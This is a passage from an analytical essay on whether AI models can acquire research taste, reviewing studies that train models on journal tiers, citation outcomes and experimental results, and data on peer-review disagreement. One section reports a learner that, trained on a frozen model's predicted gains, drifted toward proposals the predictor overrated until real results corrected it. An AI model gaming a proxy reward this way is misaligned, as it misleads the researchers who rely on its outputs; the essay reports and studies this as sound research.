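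General-purpose models could therefore already predict fairly well which management ideas end up in better journals. Much of the improvement from fine-tuning came from learning the field's cutoffs between journal tiers. An advisor choosing among three projects needs to know which is best, not which tier each belongs to, and fine-tuning improved performance on that task by about eight points.

### Recognising the journal

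A model might also work out the tier from a pitch's topic. In psychology, where the fine-tuned models did best, the fair tier includes the *Journal of Happiness Studies* and *Psychology of Women Quarterly*. The limited tier includes *Psychology of Religion and Spirituality* and the *Journal of Reproductive and Infant Psychology*. A model that had learned to answer "limited" whenever a pitch mentioned prayer would often be right, even if it couldn't tell a good study of prayer from a bad one. The top two tiers also contain three journals that mostly publish reviews, so a model could infer that a pitch surveying a literature belongs in one of those tiers.

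The pattern of errors in economics fits this explanation. The best model was right 97.4% of the time when it answered "fair" and 90.9% when it answered "limited". Those tiers include many specialist journals, on subjects such as health economics, emerging markets and agriculture. It was right only 63.9% of the time when it answered "exceptional" and 47.6% when it answered "strong". Telling an exceptional economics paper from a strong one is closer to what people mean by taste, and the model was much worse at it.

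Gong and colleagues reply that if surface cues were enough, models without fine-tuning would not score near chance, since they were probably trained on text about journal rankings. But the main test asked those models to judge an idea's contribution and didn't name the journals in each tier, so they had little basis for connecting prayer with a low tier. Fine-tuning supplied thousands of examples of that kind of connection. In a side test, Gong and colleagues defined the tiers for frontier models by well-known lists of journals. The models still scored below the fine-tuned ones, but they routinely matched pitches to journals by style and topic, so Gong and colleagues kept the side test out of their main comparison. A fine-tuned model may be doing the same matching, but its one-word answer wouldn't show it.

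Two further tests leave the question open. Gong and colleagues cut the management pitches to between 40 and 60 words, which removed much of the theory and the claims of importance. The fine-tuned GPT-4.1 fell only from 55.0% to 49.2%, so it was not relying mainly on polished wording, though a much smaller version fell from 57.5% to 33.3%. But a shortened pitch still includes its topic. The researchers also tested the management models on the other seven fields, where the averages ranged from 32.4% to 37.9%. Most of what the models had learned was therefore specific to management. That would be expected if each field has its own standards, but also if the models had learned which topics go with which management journals.

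A better test would use pairs of pitches on the same narrow topic, one from a high-tier journal and one from a low-tier journal. If the fine-tuned models kept most of their advantage on these pairs, the objection about topic would be much weaker.

### Whether putting the standards into words loses them

Gong and colleagues also trained models on the management record by reinforcement learning and had them write out their reasoning before each answer. An answer earned 1 point for the right tier, 0.3 for a neighbouring tier and nothing for any other. It also earned nothing if the reasoning pointed to a different tier from the answer. This method scored 40.3%, while the four models that learned directly from labelled examples scored between 55.0% and 59.2%. Extended reasoning did not help GPT-5.5 either, which scored 31.2% with it and 32.3% without it across all eight fields.

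Gong and colleagues conclude that "tacit standards do not survive the channel of explicit instruction". In their view, a model can learn the standards from examples, but does worse if a prompt describes them or if it has to reason before giving a verdict. They cite psychological research in which people made worse overall judgments after analysing their reasons. If they are right, an advisor's bare verdicts may be more useful to a model than his explanations.

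The experiment doesn't support such a general conclusion, because the scoring may have held the reasoning models back. Suppose the four tiers are equally common in training. A model that always answers "strong" is exactly right a quarter of the time and one tier away half the time, so it earns 0.25 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.40 points per pitch, compared with 0.325 for one that always answers "exceptional". Partial credit therefore rewards a model for staying near the middle when it is unsure, but the final test counts only exact answers. And reinforcement learning with written reasoning has worked well on another part of the scientific record.

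### Learning from citations

Tong and colleagues used this method to train Scientific Judge, the model that compares papers by predicted citations. They drew its pairs from 2.1 million papers posted to the preprint server arXiv up to the end of 2024, matching them by subfield and approximate date. Write $c_{\text{hi}}$ for the higher citation count in a pair and $c_{\text{lo}}$ for the lower one. They kept the pair only if

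$$c_{\text{hi}} - c_{\text{lo}} \ge 8 \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{c_{\text{hi}} - c_{\text{lo}}}{c_{\text{hi}}} \ge 0.3$$

A pair of papers with 20 and 12 citations qualifies because the gap of 8 is 40% of the higher count, but a pair with 100 and 80 does not because the gap is only 20%. This filter left 720,341 pairs, about 83% of them in physics.

For each pair, the model read the titles, abstracts and dates and wrote eight separate answers, each with its reasoning and a choice of paper. A correct choice earned a reward of 1 and a wrong one earned 0. Training then compared each answer's reward $r_i$ with the rewards of the whole group:

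$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

If six of the eight answers are correct, the mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct answer gets a value of about +0.58 and each wrong one about −1.73. Training uses these values to make correct answers more likely and wrong ones less likely. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, the model learns nothing from the pair. The reward depends only on the choice, so the model can use any reasoning that predicts citations.

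Tong and colleagues tested the result on 1,000 held-out pairs with larger citation gaps, of at least 32 citations and at least half the higher count. A choice counted as correct only if the model made it with the pair shown in both orders, so random guessing would score 25%. Training raised the score of a model with 30 billion parameters from 69.7% to 82.7%, and that of one with 4 billion from 58.1% to 77.3%. GPT-5.4, a much more general model with no special training for the task, scored 81.6%. The larger trained model's lead of 11 pairs in 1,000 is too small to show that it is better at the task.

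GPT-5.4's score suggests that a strong general model already has most of this skill, though the model might just remember which papers became famous. But memory can't explain Scientific Judge's gain from training. Training raised the larger version's score from 69.6% to 81.4% on papers from September to December 2025, which appeared after the release of Tong and colleagues' base model.

Part of the skill also carried over to new fields. Tong and colleagues trained another copy of the larger model only on computer science, and its accuracy rose from 64.4% to 70.9% in physics and from 79.9% to 83.3% in mathematics. Training on all the fields in the dataset had raised accuracy to 81.2% in physics and 89.7% in mathematics, so a little over a third of the gain came without any examples from the field being tested. On 160 pairs of preprints from biology, which was not in the dataset, the full training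 raised accuracy from 65.0% to 70.6%. Citation patterns in different sciences evidently have something in common, which could be a standard of good work or a tendency to overvalue broad claims.

### Fame and fashion

Citation counts reflect fame as well as quality. *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?* (2026) attributes the concentration of scientific credit, known as the Matthew effect, to status, visibility and the citations a paper already has. A paper by a well-known author gets more citations early on, and these lead more people to find it and cite it. A model that learned to recognise work from famous laboratories would therefore predict citations well, even if it had no research taste.

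Tong and colleagues addressed this with 541 pairs in which both papers came from the same computer science professor, in the same subfield and the same three months. They matched the papers in another 245 pairs more closely by topic, using software that measures how similar two abstracts are in meaning. Training still raised accuracy by 8.3 to 11.8 points across the two sets and both sizes of model. So famous authors, rich universities and popular subfields can't explain all of Scientific Judge's gain. Gong and colleagues removed authors' names from their pitches but ran no matched comparisons of this kind, so explanations like these are harder to rule out for their result.

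Matching by author does not remove the effect of a paper's own fame. In one test pair, Scientific Judge correctly picked a technical report on Google's Gemini 2.5 models over a paper on extracting structured information from documents, and its written reasoning included Google's "brand power". In another, it picked a paper on scaling up reinforcement learning over one on formally verified methods, and part of its stated reasoning was that the first was in a "trending" area. A model's stated reasons may not be what produced its answer, but these are good reasons to expect a paper to be cited. They would be poor reasons for an advisor to choose a student's project, unless he cared only about its popularity.

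Matching papers by topic also doesn't remove the effect of fashion on citations. Two papers on training language models can have very similar abstracts even if only one uses a technique that is popular that month. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that their controls cannot remove every bias from citations.

They tested Scientific Judge on two other measures, and take its gains on both as evidence that its judgment is general. On 611 pairs of submissions to a machine-learning conference, training raised agreement with the reviewers' scores from 76.8% to 88.5%. This is good evidence that the model learned more than popularity, because reviewers score a paper before it has had much time to collect citations. The pairs were easy, however. Tong and colleagues drew them from the best-rated and worst-rated tenths of each year's papers, after removing the papers on which reviewers disagreed most.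 Accuracy at predicting attention in the news, on social media and in similar outlets rose from 78.1% to 86.3%, but this gain fits the objection about fame at least as well as it fits the idea of general judgment.

*ReviewGuard* (2026), which describes a reviewing model trained on citation outcomes, acknowledges that topic, venue, authorship and the adoption of benchmarks all affect citation counts. It warns against using predicted citations to decide which papers to preserve, because of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being useful once people aim at it. Tong and colleagues, however, do aim at predicted citations when they use Scientific Judge to train an idea generator, Scientific Thinker.

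*MIRAI* (2026) notes that raw citation counts disadvantage recent work and early-career researchers. It relies mainly on PageRank, which gives a citation more weight if the citing paper is itself highly cited. PageRank is better at identifying milestone papers, but it still depends on who cites whom, so it can't remove the Matthew effect.

Gong and colleagues think journal tiers avoid these problems. They argue that citations take years to accumulate and depend on the journal's prestige and the author's connections. Acceptance by a journal is the judgment itself, made before any citations exist. That is a real advantage, but the tiers still depend partly on citations. In seven of the eight fields, Gong and colleagues used citation statistics, including the journal impact factor, to check each journal's tier. *Excessive use, ill use and misuse of Bibliometrics* (2026) describes how impact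 factors push scholars towards prestigious journals instead of important or innovative work, and disadvantage topics with naturally low citation rates. A model trained on the tiers could learn both distortions.

Gong and colleagues concede that their models may inherit a preference for incremental over novel work and for the dominant paradigm. A larger record can't average out a shared bias like this. They recommend using the models to sort the clear cases and leaving the uncertain ones to human reviewers. But this could still screen out a good, unusual idea, because a model can predict confidently and correctly that the field will dislike it.

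The record may also come to reflect the models that learn from it. In *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?*, eleven language models chose which papers to cite from lists with invented author names and hidden citation counts. Their choices still concentrated on many of the same papers, and the best mixture of models removed less than half of the excess concentration. If researchers let language models choose their references, citations will increasingly record the models' preferences, and a later model trained on those citations will learn these preferences as if they were the field's.

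### Finished papers and abandoned ideas

Both systems learned from finished papers, which is a more serious limitation than fame or fashion because none of the controls addresses it. Every pitch in Gong and colleagues' data, even in the limited tier, came from an article that a journal had accepted. Preprints don't have to pass peer review, but somebody still had to complete the work and write it up. Polanyi thought apprentices learn partly from hearing a master consider the many possibilities that come to nothing, and almost none of these appear in either dataset.

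The conference submissions partly fill this gap because they include papers that reviewers rejected. They show that a model trained on citations can often recognise a finished paper that experts consider poor, but not whether it can recognise a project that will never produce a paper.

Finished papers also reveal how the research turned out. The pitches were supposed to leave out results, but the one about gaming refers to "actual hiring biases", so a reader can tell that employers did mark gamers down. Another, about people who work hard for their families, describes the research as revealing the "dark side" of that motivation. Scientific Judge was given even more information about results, since an abstract normally states the main finding. Both systems were therefore, to some extent, judging after the outcome was known. Researchers could remove this advantage by using plans written before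 the work began, such as grant applications or registered study protocols, and following what became of them.

In one respect, these experiments give cleaner evidence than Collins's laboratories that judgment can be passed to a learner. The same model took the same test with and without training, so there is no selection effect, and the test items were new to it. But the model learned from a whole field, and most of what it learned was how that field receives completed work.

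Advisors use this knowledge too. The advisor who crossed out two of his student's three ideas said that one would probably work but nobody would use the answer. A model trained on citations has been shown many papers that worked but that few people used, so it might well have predicted the same for that project. He rejected the other idea because it felt like a dead end. To learn that judgment, a model would need records of dead ends, which researchers mostly leave in private notes and correspondence, if they write them down at all.

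## The view that taste comes from running experiments and seeing results

On this view, research taste is skill at predicting what will happen if you try something, and it improves as you compare your predictions with the results. A learner who runs her own experiments therefore doesn't need anyone else's record of dead ends, because she will soon have many of her own. An advisor who says a project feels like a dead end is making a prediction based on the hundreds of projects he has watched succeed or fail. His student relies on that prediction because she hasn't had time to see that many results herself.

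If an advisor only gives students faster access to other people's results, a learner who could get enough results directly wouldn't need one. AI agents may soon be able to do this, since they can run experiments day and night and study the logs of thousands of others. Results would also provide a standard of good taste that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion.

### Measuring taste in GPU hours

Jaffe and Sherburn built TasteVal to measure how well a model chooses experiments, separately from how well it writes code. They split the work between two AI agents. The Researcher, the model under test, describes each experiment in words but cannot run anything. The Coder, always Claude Opus 4.8, turns the description into code, runs it on a single H100 (a data-centre GPU) and reports the numbers. The Coder must not fill in a vague plan, interpret the results or suggest what to try next, and another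 model checks its reports for such help. Human experts worked through the same Coder, which wasn't told whether its instructions came from a person or a model. The split does not seem to handicap models, since Opus 4.8 had a compute multiplier of 0.84 as a Researcher and 0.80 when it also did its own coding.

Jaffe and Sherburn wrote eight tasks, ranging from choosing training data for a language model to making a model resist malicious prompts. They keep the tasks secret so that no model can train on the answers, but they published one they had decided not to use. In it, the Researcher picks 500 million tokens (word fragments) of training text from about 5 billion tokens of unfiltered web pages in nine languages. A fixed script trains a small model on the selection and measures its average prediction error, weighting every language equally. The pool has 1.47 billion tokens of Mandarin and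 only 12 million of Zulu, so giving each language an equal share means repeating the Zulu pages between four and five times. The Researcher must decide whether a fifth pass over the Zulu pages improves the model more than new Mandarin text would, and how much GPU time to use finding out.

Each run gets 40 hours of GPU time within a limit of 120 wall-clock hours. Thinking does not count toward the GPU time. The Researcher receives a score for every solution it submits, but its final result comes from hidden test data.

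The 24 human experts had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Jaffe and Sherburn paid each of them to spend 4 to 16 hours reading the relevant literature before starting. At least two experts attempted each task, without AI help in designing or interpreting experiments, and the best attempt became the baseline. This is a demanding standard because a model's result is the average of six runs per task, not its best run.

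### The compute multiplier

Two runs rarely end with the same score, so Jaffe and Sherburn compare them at the lower of the two final scores. Write $s$ for that score and $C(s)$ for the GPU hours a run needed to reach it. The model's compute multiplier is then

$$M = \frac{C_{\text{expert}}(s)}{C_{\text{model}}(s)}$$

where the run with the lower final score counts as having used its whole budget. Suppose the expert finishes at a score of 1 after 40 hours, while the model passes 1 after 20 hours and finishes at 1.5. The lower final score is the expert's, so $M = 40/20 = 2$. If the model instead finishes at 0.6, a score the expert passed after 10 hours, then $M = 10/40 = 0.25$. Jaffe and Sherburn combine runs and tasks with a geometric mean, so a multiplier of 4 on one task and 0.25 on another average to 1.

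The ratio is uninformative when a model is far from the expert's level. A model that finishes at 5 in the first example has the same multiplier as one that finishes at 1.5, and the expert's first attempt may beat everything a weak model produces. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore compare each model with GPT-4, the experts or Opus 5.0, whichever is closest in date, and convert the result into expert units.

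The table gives some of their results. The last column compares final scores regardless of GPU time, on a scale where 0 is the score of a deliberately naive solution and 1 is the best expert's score.

| Researcher | Compute multiplier (95% interval) | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 (1.15 to 4.37) | 1.14 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.72 (0.75 to 3.70) | 1.09 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 (0.77 to 3.02) | 1.13 |
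| Claude Opus 5.0 | 1.29 (0.69 to 2.33) | 1.11 |
| Best expert on each task | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.28 (0.16 to 0.54) | 0.70 |
| o1 | 0.07 (0.03 to 0.14) | 0.22 |
| GPT-4 | 0.03 (0.01 to 0.08) | 0.22 |

Opus 5.5 is the only model here whose whole interval lies above the experts. Its runs cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for a human run including salary. The intervals are wide because there are only eight tasks and a model's multiplier can vary greatly between them. Jaffe and Sherburn are more confident in the trend than in any single model's figure.

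The best models' compute multiplier doubled every 14 months until the release of GPT-5.2 in December 2025, and since then it has doubled every 3.0 months (95% interval 1.7 to 5.0). Final scores have not accelerated in the same way. They doubled about every 14.6 months from 2023 to 2026.

The two trends are compatible because improvement usually slows down during a run. Suppose an expert reaches 0.9 after 20 hours and 1.0 after 40. A model that stays 0.1 ahead throughout reaches 1.0 after 20 hours and ends at 1.1. Its multiplier is 2, although its final result is only 10% better. The figures for Opus 5.5 look much like this. Near the experts' level, a small improvement in score can produce a large increase in the multiplier, which may account for part of the acceleration. The three-month doubling describes savings in GPU time, so it doesn't mean that research results become twice as good every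 three months.

### Whether this is taste

One objection is that reaching a high score quickly is optimisation, which is a useful engineering skill but not what people admire in a great advisor. The Researcher never chooses the problem. It also gets a reliable score, typically within ten minutes of submitting a solution, and few scientists ever have feedback like that.

Jaffe and Sherburn already concede much of this, since they claim to measure only the experimental part of taste. To examine how original the solutions were, they had an AI model with web access sort 540 of the tested models' final submissions into four classes: tuned versions of a known recipe, new combinations of known parts, changes to the structure of a known part, and solutions with a new part. It put none in the last class, and it found no inventions among about 1,600 other experiments from the strongest runs. Jaffe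 and Sherburn describe the models' progress so far as "shallow and moderate optimization".

However, the experts didn't invent anything either. Of their submissions, 20% were tuned recipes, 72% were new combinations and 8% changed a known part. The lack of inventions doesn't distinguish the models from people with recognised taste. It suggests that these tasks, or 40 hours of GPU time, didn't require invention. The multiplier also reflects more than tuning. Most runs with multipliers below 0.5 were tuned recipes, while new combinations were the most common class above that.

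The supplied score is a more serious problem, because it removes the need to judge what to measure. Jaffe and Sherburn rewrote four tasks so that the Researcher knew that a hidden score existed but not how it was calculated. On these tasks, Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four tasks, neither drop is statistically significant, and the comparison is unfair to the models because the experts had been able to see their scores. Without a visible score, both models almost always built their own tests. Opus 5.0 often used public datasets that resembled its guess about the hidden data, while Opus 4.5 mostly set aside some of its training data, which often predicted the real score poorly.

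A good multiplier can also hide a weakness in one part of reading results. Fable 5.1 used its GPU time efficiently, with a multiplier of 1.72, but unlike the strongest experts, it rarely repeated an experiment to check whether a gain was real.

Jaffe and Sherburn call what they measured "experimental taste", which is reasonable because an advisor does need to know which experiment to run next. Calling it simply "taste" causes trouble, as their own forecasting exercise shows. When they put their doubling rate into the AI Futures Model, a simulation of how fast AI might speed up AI research, the chance that improvements in taste alone would make progress accelerate without limit rose from 51% to 88%. This calculation assumes that the unmeasured parts of taste, such as choosing problems, improve as fast as the measured part. Anyone who thinks TasteVal measures mainly optimisation will reject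 that assumption, and Jaffe and Sherburn call the result a naive extrapolation.

### Prediction and choice

TasteVal shows that results can measure part of taste, but not that the models learned it from results. The models had also read the literature, and their gains may come from getting better at everything. A more direct test is whether better researchers are better at predicting the results of their experiments.

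Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from earlier runs, given each run's previous experiments and their scores. They divided each error by the run's typical change from one score to the next. Guessing that the score would stay the same gave an average error of 0.608, and random variation made it impossible to get below about 0.211. The best models have closed half of the gap between these two errors, and newer models generally predict better than older ones.

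In another of their tests, Opus 5.0 had to keep thinking between experiments until it had produced 200,000 tokens or the current experiment had finished. It began to write down numerical predictions in advance and list the results that would make it abandon an experiment. It needed 1.38 times less GPU time to reach the same score, though the interval (0.86 to 2.18) includes 1, which would mean no improvement. It also read more of the literature, so better prediction may not explain the whole gain.

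Kanke's experiments show why prediction is not enough. His agents forecast the probability that each result would pass a threshold they had set. Counting a pass as 1 and a failure as 0, the forecasts had a mean squared error of 0.192, compared with 0.240 for always giving the average pass rate from the other papers. A fresh copy of the same model, shown only the paper and the plans, predicted the results about as well as the agent that had designed the experiments.

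When the agents ranked their proposals, they tended to put the safe ones first. The result passed the threshold in 47% of the experiments they ranked top and 29% of those they ranked last. But a safe experiment often teaches little. If $p$ is the probability of passing, the expected information in a pass-or-fail result is

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits. An experiment with a 50% chance of passing yields 1 bit, while one with a 95% chance yields only 0.29. A researcher who wanted a perfect forecasting record could get it by never testing anything uncertain. Nor does maximising information solve the problem, since a coin toss also yields 1 bit. The researcher needs to know which uncertain answers would be useful, and skill at prediction doesn't supply that.

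### Learning from past experiments

A model can study far more past experiments than a person could run. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026) describes research world models, which are language models that predict the result of an experiment without running it. The models were given knowledge drawn from over 2,600 machine-learning experiments, which had used more than 171,000 GPU hours, or almost 20 years on a single GPU. For new experiments in the same setting, this knowledge improved the match between the predicted and actual rankings by 0.27, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means the same order. It also helped agents that could run only a limited number of experiments. Their best improvement was 15.8% larger with knowledge from the same setting and 11.6% larger with knowledge from other settings, so most of the benefit carried over to settings that the past experiments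 had not covered.

Failed experiments are part of this education. *MLE-World* (2026) describes a model that predicts a machine-learning program's output before it runs. Its training data came from AI agents' attempts at 17 engineering tasks, and its developers deliberately kept the failed attempts. A predictor trained only on clean runs is least accurate on faulty programs, the ones an agent most needs to avoid. Unlike researchers, these agents log every failed attempt automatically, but a program crash is a much simpler failure than a fruitless research project.

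Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, went further and trained a model to propose better experiments. Each proposal was a change to the way a small language model learns, such as a different architecture or optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the model's parameters). If $b$ is the small model's prediction error under the standard recipe and $\ell$ is its error after the change, the gain is

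$$g = b - \ell$$

so a positive gain means the change helped.

Reinforcement learning could use this gain as the reward, but computing each reward would require training a model. In an example from Lin and colleagues, 100 rounds of learning, with 32 starting points per round and 8 proposals per starting point, would take 25,600 training runs. At 45 GPU hours per run, that is 1,152,000 GPU hours, which would cost more than $16 million.

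Lin and colleagues used predicted gains instead. GPT-6 Sol, whose parameters stayed frozen, predicted the gain from each new proposal using the records of 100 real experiments in its prompt. The learner, a model with 27 billion parameters, trained on these predictions. It got less reward for repeating an old proposal or making one that nobody could implement, and a small bonus for unusual kinds of change. At three points during training, the researchers ran some of the proposals with the highest predicted gains and added the results to the records. The whole process used 200 real experiments.

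They then ran every model's proposals on tasks they had kept out of training. The table shows results for ordinary language models, which write one token at a time. Gains are in thousandths of a bit per byte of text.

| Proposer | Average gain | Proposals that made things worse |
|---|---|---|
| Learner before training | −7.94 | 70.4% |
| Same model, with 300 past experiments in its prompt | 4.04 | 40.8% |
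| GPT-6 Sol | 6.51 | 52.5% |
| GPT-6 Sol, with 300 past experiments in its prompt | 6.15 | 29.6% |
| Learner fine-tuned to imitate 300 past proposals | −12.19 | 71.5% |
| Learner fine-tuned to imitate only the successful ones | −22.95 | 66.5% |
| Learner trained on predicted gains | 17.06 | 39.2% |

The trained learner had by far the highest average, but it beat GPT-6 Sol given past experiments on only 51.7% of the 60 starting points, so its lead came mainly from larger margins when it won. Lin and colleagues also held out a whole family of language models, Qwen3, from both the training and the records. On Qwen3, the learner's average gain was 53.72, compared with 21.63 for the best alternative. The learner's training data cost about a third less to produce than the 300 real experiments given to GPT-6 Sol.

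Imitating successful proposals made the learner worse than it was without training. Lin and colleagues conclude that a few hundred past proposals are too few to learn from by imitation. The learner improved when it made its own proposals and got a verdict on each. Defenders of shared practice also say that a learner needs verdicts on its own choices, but here nearly all the verdicts came from another model's predictions.

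Those predictions needed regular correction. When Lin and colleagues never updated the records, GPT-6 Sol at first picked the better of two proposals 72% of the time. By the end of a longer training run, it was right only 37% of the time, which is worse than guessing, compared with 61% when the records were regularly updated. Training had steered the learner towards proposals that GPT-6 Sol overrated. For one family of models, GPT-6 Sol predicted that an optimiser change would help, but it did harm. Without updates, the share of the learner's proposals for that family that included the change rose from 30% to 79%. When real results corrected the prediction, the share fell to 8%.

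This is good evidence that a system can acquire part of research taste from experimental results without a human advisor. It doesn't show that results alone are enough. GPT-6 Sol could make useful predictions from 100 experiments partly because it had already learned a lot about machine learning from text. But the learner made better proposals than GPT-6 Sol, so it wasn't merely copying the model that scored it.

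Pan and colleagues found a similar improvement in software engineering. The model they trained on a teacher's hindsight improved from 30.0% to 47.9% on programming tasks it had never seen, where guessing gives 25%. A separate coding agent completed 14.6% of 41 new tasks without advice, 33.7% with the trained model's advice and 39.0% with perfect advice. But the advice also described the decisions the agent would face and its options, which they had taken from earlier runs on the same tasks. Part of the gain may have come from this information rather than from better judgment.

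### Results that come late or never

The experiments in these studies gave results within hours or days. Judgment gets much worse when the evidence comes later, even within a single task. Pan and colleagues sorted the decisions in their study by how soon the better option became clear. The 14 models they tested were right 62.3% of the time on average when a decisive fact was already visible, but only 21.0% of the time, no better than guessing, when it took substantial further work to tell which option was better. The models reasoned longest about this second group of decisions, but the extra reasoning didn't help. Some of these decisions may have been unpredictable for anyone, in which case experience wouldn't help.

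Slow results also limit how fast a system can learn. Lin and colleagues corrected their predictor three times, and each correction depended on what the learner had proposed since the last one. If every experiment took a year, the corrections alone would take three years. More computers would allow more experiments per round but would not shorten the rounds. By then, the field might have moved on, and some of the early lessons would no longer apply.

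A system could instead learn from early signs of success, such as a promising pilot study. But these are proxies, and the optimiser example shows what can happen when a learner pursues a predicted success that nobody checks. The system might also learn on fast experiments and apply the same judgment to slow ones. The learner's success with an unfamiliar family of language models somewhat supports this idea, but moving from one family to another is a much smaller step than moving from a two-day training run to a ten-year study of ageing.

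Running an experiment doesn't always show whether it was a good choice. In the opening example, the advisor called one project a dead end, and running it could have proved him right or wrong. He thought nobody would use the answer to the other, and running that one would show only that it worked. Whether people use the answer is also a result, but it takes years to appear and, like citations, depends on fashion. Agents also look weak at choosing such questions, since Kanke's AI reviewers judged that only 5% of the experiments opened a new direction.

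Research on preventing rare disasters is harder still, because when a disaster doesn't happen, there is little evidence of which precaution prevented it. Researchers then have to use expert opinion as the standard, as in the test on AI safety proposals by Baig and colleagues. A system that learns from these opinions is again learning from people, and how much it can learn is limited by how far they agree.

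## The view that experts agree too little for taste to be passed on

If two respected advisors looked at the student's three project ideas, they might cross out different ones. Sceptics think this happens so often that there is no common standard to pass on. On their view, "taste" mixes advisors' private preferences with whatever the field finds exciting that year. A student could still pick up her advisor's preferences, and a model could learn to predict them, but this wouldn't make either of them better at choosing research.

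### Agreement beyond chance

Simple agreement rates can make judges look more consistent than they are. Two reviewers who each reject 90% of papers at random will agree 82% of the time, mostly because they reject the same papers. Researchers correct for this with a statistic called kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of items on which the judges agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each judge gives each verdict. A kappa of 0 means they agree only as often as they would by chance, and 1 means they always agree.

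*A Reliability-Generalization Study of Journal Peer Reviews* (Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel, 2010) combined 48 studies of journal reviewing, covering 19,443 manuscripts. The average kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.17, with a 95% interval from 0.13 to 0.21. If two reviewers each accept half of the manuscripts, they would agree on 50% of them by chance, and on only 58.5% with a kappa of 0.17.

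The 48 management experts who rated pitches for Gong and colleagues agreed even less, with a kappa of 0.047. But kappa treats "exceptional" and "strong" as no closer than "exceptional" and "limited". A related statistic that gives credit for near misses was 0.307. The experts roughly agreed on which pitches were better but set different cutoffs between tiers, which matters less for choosing among projects.

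Gong and colleagues also found that career stage, confidence and familiarity with the topic did not predict which experts' ratings would match the journals' tiers. However, each expert rated only eight pitches, so the experiment could easily have missed real differences between them.

### Two committees for the same papers

The best-known test of agreement took place at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. In 2014 its chairs, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, sent about a tenth of the submissions to two separate committees. Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, give the decisions on the 166 papers that both committees finished reviewing:

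| | Committee 1 accepted | Committee 1 rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Committee 2 accepted | 22 | 22 |
| Committee 2 rejected | 21 | 101 |

The committees agreed on 123 papers, or 74.1%. One committee accepted 25.9% of the papers and the other accepted 26.5%, so they would have agreed on 61.3% by chance. Kappa is therefore (0.741 − 0.613) / (1 − 0.613), or 0.33. This is about twice the average for journal reviewers, probably because each committee combined the opinions of at least three people. Even so, each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

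Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, repeated the experiment at the 2021 conference with 882 papers. The committees disagreed on 23.0% of them, compared with the 35.1% expected by chance, which gives a kappa of about 0.34. The number of submissions had grown more than fivefold, but agreement had hardly changed. *The Review Lottery* (2026), which estimates reviewing noise at another conference, ICLR, finds about the same rate of disagreement for 2021 when it simulates committees of three.

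The committees agreed least about the papers they rated highest. If the 2021 conference had accepted only the papers chosen for talks and special mention, one committee would have picked 29 and the other 25, with three in common. That is only 8% better than chance. People admire great advisors for spotting the outstanding idea among several good ones, and the committees showed little shared ability to do this.

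Many of the other disagreements were about borderline papers. Beygelzimer and colleagues later showed the area chairs, who oversee reviewers, what the other committee had written. In 48% of their answers, the chairs called the paper borderline and saw no real disagreement. In 45% they stood by their own committee, and in 7% they thought the other committee was right. But in a survey at the same conference, even co-authors, who know their joint work well, disagreed roughly a third of the time about which of their papers was better.

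Cortes and Lawrence tried to measure how much of a score is personal opinion. They modelled the score that reviewer $j$ gives paper $i$ as

$$y_{ij} = f_i + b_j + \epsilon_{ij}$$

where $f_i$ is the part that all reviewers of the paper share, $b_j$ is how generous the reviewer is in general, and $\epsilon_{ij}$ is that reviewer's own opinion of that paper. The variances of these parts came to 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27. Once they had removed general harshness or generosity, about half of the variation was personal opinion.

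This estimate probably overstates how much the scores reflect a paper's quality. If reviewers' personal opinions were independent, averaging three scores would cancel much of the difference between them, and the two committees' average scores should have had a correlation of 1.28 / (1.28 + 1.27/3), or 0.75. The actual correlation was 0.55. Reviewers on the same committee may have influenced one another, in which case the model counted some of their shared opinion as the paper's quality.

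### Reviews and later citations

Cortes and Lawrence also checked how often other researchers had cited the papers seven years later. Among the 414 accepted papers, the correlation between review scores and citations (on a logarithmic scale) was 0.05, which is indistinguishable from zero. Among the 680 rejected papers they traced, it was 0.22. They concluded that reviewers were better at recognising weak papers than strong ones. One rejected paper received more citations than all but two of the accepted papers.

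The result for accepted papers is less damning than it may seem, because nearly all of these papers had scored well, and a narrow range of scores makes any correlation harder to detect. Citations are also an imperfect proxy. But reviewers had separately marked whether each paper might have a major impact, which is closer to research taste than a general quality score, and these marks had a correlation of only 0.16 with the citations of accepted papers. The two committees also agreed less about impact, the question an advisor most needs to answer, than about quality. The correlation between their ratings was 0.27 for impact and 0.55 for quality, though part of the difference may come from the impact rating having only two options.

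### Judging plans before the work

Grant reviewers judge plans, as advisors do, rather than the finished papers that NeurIPS reviewers read. Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026), in *Why do reviewers disagree?*, collected 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders. They measured reliability as the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between applications. For a single reviewer, this share ranged from 0.18 to 0.29 across the funders.

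Averaging several reviewers makes the score more reliable. If $r$ is the reliability of one reviewer, the reliability of an average of $k$ independent reviewers is

$$R_k = \frac{kr}{1 + (k-1)r}$$

To reach a reliability of 0.75, a common threshold for "good", the most consistent funder would need 8 reviewers and the least consistent would need 14. The funders used between 3 and 5 on average.

Hesselberg and colleagues found that reviewers chosen for their knowledge of the subject disagreed roughly 15% more than general panel members, although the researchers had expected them to agree more. The specialists may notice more that is open to dispute, or they may get the most difficult applications. Either way, the result counts against the idea that experts would agree if they knew the subject better.

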